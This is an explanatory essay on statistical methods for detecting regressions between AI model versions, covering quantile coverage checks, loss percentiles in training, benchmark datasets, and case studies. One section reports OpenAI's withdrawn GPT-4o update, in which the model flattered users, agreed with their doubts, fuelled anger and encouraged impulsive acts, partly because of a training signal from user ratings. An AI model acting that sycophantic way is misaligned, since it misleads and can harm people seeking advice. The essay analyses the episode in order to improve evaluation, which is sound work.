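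One of their further analyses is closer to a regression on model version. They modelled the 98th percentile as a function of model size and release date, with an indicator for late releases and the product of that indicator and size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98th percentile rose from .03 at the start of the data to .94 at the end on the MATH problems, and from .15 to .52 on MMLU-Pro. The late-release indicator has the same role as the version column in a study of an update, but the early and late models are different populations. Each score is also an average over a benchmark's items, so setting τ to .10 would describe the weakest models of a given size rather than the items on which a given model does worst.

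Most of the leaderboard's models are also adaptations of a small set of base models, as Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. Only about 2% of models lie above each curve, and if most of those came from a few base models, the curve would depend mainly on those few. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit could lie above their curve if the data underrepresent a better training method.

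### A coverage check for updates

To adapt the check to an update, an evaluator could fit the old version's 10th percentile score as a function of item features, such as prompt length, and measure what share of the new version's scores fall below that curve. If the lower tail hasn't moved, about 10% will. A share well above 10% is evidence that the tail has dropped.

In this constructed example, the new version has a higher average than the old one on 500 items.

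| Prompt length | Items | Old version's 10th percentile | New scores below it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | .60 | 10 | 5% |
| Medium | 200 | .45 | 18 | 9% |
| Long | 100 | .30 | 37 | 37% |
| All | 500 | | 65 | 13% |

The overall share is only slightly too high, but more than a third of the long prompts score below the old version's 10th percentile for long prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage separately at different compute levels for the same reason.

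If the curve were exact and the items independent, the overall share would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and 13% would be significantly above 10%. If the curve had been estimated from another 500 independent items, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, and the difference would no longer be significant. When both versions answer the same items, the evaluator can instead count the items that crossed the curve. If 24 items dropped below it and nine rose above it, increasing the number below from 50 to 65, McNemar's test gives a one-sided p-value of .007, with items classed as above or below the curve instead of right or wrong. The evaluator should fit the curve to a separate set of items, because a curve fitted to these old scores would also fit their chance errors, but not the chance errors in the new scores.

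Unequal numbers of answers can also cause a false alarm. In the earlier example, where every item has a pass probability of .70, a curve fitted to 50 answers per item lies at .62. If the new version answers each item only ten times, 35% of its scores will fall below that curve. With 50 answers from each version, about 8% of scores will lie below .62 and 14% at or below it, because many scores are exactly .62. The right baseline for the new version's share is therefore the old version's share on the same items with the same number of answers, rather than 10%. Even then, noise will move unchanged items across the curve in both directions and make a real fall harder to see.

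The check is attractive for monitoring live requests because an operator could store the curve and keep using it after the vendor has retired the old version. However, a change in the requests can raise the share of scores below the curve, just as a change in the model can. Suppose 10% of requests are of a hard kind that always scores below the curve, and all others score above it. If the hard kind grows to 15% of requests, the share below the curve also rises to 15%, even if the same model is still running. Item features correct for this only if they capture what makes the new requests harder.

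The check also shares the limitations of a score quantile, and it ignores how much an item's score changes. For a medium-length prompt, a drop from .46 to .44 counts the same as a drop from .90 to zero.

### Percentiles of loss during training

Developers watch another average during training, the mean loss on text the model is not trained on. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Higher loss is worse, so the harmful tail is the upper one. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) compared the mean of these losses with their median and upper percentiles, and found that the middle and the tail of the distribution can move in opposite directions.

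In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 120 invented facts for 12 passes through the data, then tested on new phrasings of the same questions. The median, mean and 95th-percentile loss and the error rate all improved through the fifth pass. From the fifth pass to the twelfth, the median loss stayed close to zero, but the 95th percentile rose from 1.01 to 1.49 and the mean rose by 60%. The share of questions the model got wrong rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%.

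Over the 12 passes, this failure rate had a correlation of .84 with the median loss, .76 with the 95th percentile and .27 with the mean. Guo and colleagues conclude that the median tracks performance better than the mean. That holds for the run as a whole, but the median can't explain the late rise in failures, since it was already at its floor while the upper tail was getting worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that the informative part of the distribution shifted from the middle to the upper tail during training.

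The second experiment used small models trained on children's stories by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities of a "teacher". Some students learned only from the teacher's most probable next tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 200 story continuations from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile of loss | Average rating |
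|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | .609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | .632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 tokens | 1.520 | .620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 tokens | 1.568 | .596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 tokens | 1.708 | .525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student that learned from only five tokens had the worst tail and the highest rating. At a loss of 7.82, the model gave the actual next token a probability of about .0004, compared with .003 at a loss of 5.73. That matters little when the model writes its own story, because it can use a high-probability word instead of the original author's. When Guo and colleagues varied only model size, learning rate and training time, without distillation, the mean and median predicted the ratings equally well.

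So a worse tail of token losses doesn't imply a worse tail of answers, though it may cause one if a badly predicted token is the name or number that a question asks for. The failure rates and ratings in both experiments are averages, and they would look the same if a few facts or story openings had become much worse while others improved.

A different analysis of the fact-learning experiment could answer that question. Guo and colleagues sampled five answers to each of a fact's ten test phrasings, giving 50 answers per fact at each stage of training. An evaluator could use these to estimate each fact's pass probability, then compare the 10th percentile across the 120 facts after the fifth and twelfth training passes. Only 12 facts would lie below that percentile, so the comparison would detect only a large fall.

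### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests before release had generally looked good. The evaluation sets covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

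Quantiles of the existing scores would probably not have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for it in its release process, and a low percentile of coding or mathematics scores doesn't measure flattery. The user ratings were also a poor basis for a lower-tail test. A user who enjoys flattery gives a harmfully flattering response a thumbs-up, which puts it at the high end of the ratings. OpenAI had added a training signal based on those ratings, and believes this addition helped weaken the signal that had held sycophancy in check.

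An evaluator with sycophancy scores for several hundred prompts could have compared both the averages and the tails. The average might have been enough, because OpenAI describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic in general. A tail analysis would have added information if the worst responses were concentrated in certain conversations, such as those about personal crises. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, but it doesn't give results by type of conversation.

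When a product has a very large audience, any percentile can miss harm to many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. An update that seriously harms one user in a thousand would harm half a million people, but neither the 10th nor the 1st percentile would show it. A targeted set of high-risk prompts is more likely to find such cases.

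The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The company's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. A paired comparison of means or quantiles would therefore have to use the final combined version.

### Heavy users and GPT-5.6 Sol

After GPT-5.6 Sol launched in July 2026, some users complained about usage rather than quality, saying that the model's highest reasoning setting used up their allowance much faster than GPT-5.5 had. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* contrasts these complaints with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.6 was up to 54% more token-efficient in agentic coding. Both could be true, since a model can use fewer tokens on one kind of task and still use more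 in the longest sessions at the highest setting.

The evidence that OpenAI overlooked heavy users because it looked at averages is weaker. It rests on a remark by Thibault Sottiaux, cited by Xu and Wu, about a focus on average and median usage. In a statement reported by The Decoder, Sottiaux gave a different explanation: it was too easy to select the most expensive settings, and OpenAI hadn't clearly shown users how those settings affected their limits. He also acknowledged that some existing multi-agent workflows had got worse.

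Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits and easing restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily removed a five-hour usage limit for several paid plans and cut the maximum context from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 to reduce usage. The cut suggests that long requests were part of the problem. It directly affects only requests over 272,000 tokens, and the median request is probably shorter than that.

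In *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5*, Schmalbach, a heavy user, compared two 14-day periods of coding work, with 1,667 sessions under GPT-5.5 and 1,715 under Sol, both at a very high reasoning setting. Mean tokens per session rose from 7.3 million to 16.5 million. The sessions weren't matched, so harder work may explain part of the rise. A small number of very long sessions could also have produced much of the increase in the mean.

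Upper quantiles suit this problem, as Xu and Wu's token counts showed. But an item-level test would have caught the problem only if it included the long coding sessions and high settings that heavy users chose. It would also have missed users who switched after the launch to a setting that used more of their allowance, since an evaluator fixes the setting in advance. The allowance applies to a person's total usage over hours or days, so the natural unit for a launch trial is the user, not the request. OpenAI could have compared the 95th percentile of usage per person between randomly assigned groups, without needing correct answers or graders.

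### Material for a direct test

A quantile regression of item scores on model version could use existing data. The largest candidate is the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), which Krumdick and colleagues released in 2026. It has results for 65 models on 109,564 items, divided into 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks. They ran every model with the same evaluation software, so differences in test set-up are less likely to be mistaken for differences between models.

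WILD is large, but it has only one right-or-wrong result per model and item, so an item-level quantile comparison would add nothing to the two versions' accuracies. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which many customers now have to migrate between.

Krumdick and colleagues fit item-response models to the data, and an evaluator could fill the gap with quantiles of the predicted pass probabilities, but these can miss losses on individual items. The simplest such model describes each version by a single ability and assumes that a more able version has a higher chance of passing every item, so it cannot show that version getting worse on any of them. The model that Krumdick and colleagues prefer has several abilities and can represent a version that improves in one area and declines in another, but it would still tend to treat a loss confined to a few unusual items as error.

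WILD is better suited to two coarser comparisons, provided that it includes successive versions of the same model. The first uses tasks as units, since task averages don't require repeated answers. Of the 163 tasks, 16 lie below the 10th percentile, barely enough for the normal approximation by the earlier rule of thumb. But tasks from the same benchmark are related, and if their correlation were .3, the 163 tasks would provide about as much information as 65 independent ones.

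The second comparison sorts items by difficulty, using the share of other models that got each one right, much as Toloka did with its workflows. The hardest tenth would contain almost 11,000 items. If the two versions disagreed on a fifth of them, the change in average accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, assuming independent items. The comparison would show whether the new version did worse on items that are hard for models in general, but not whether it began failing items that the old version handled well.

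Xu and Wu's archive is a better starting point for a true item-level analysis because it has 50 answers per item from three successive versions, though it covers only 900 items.
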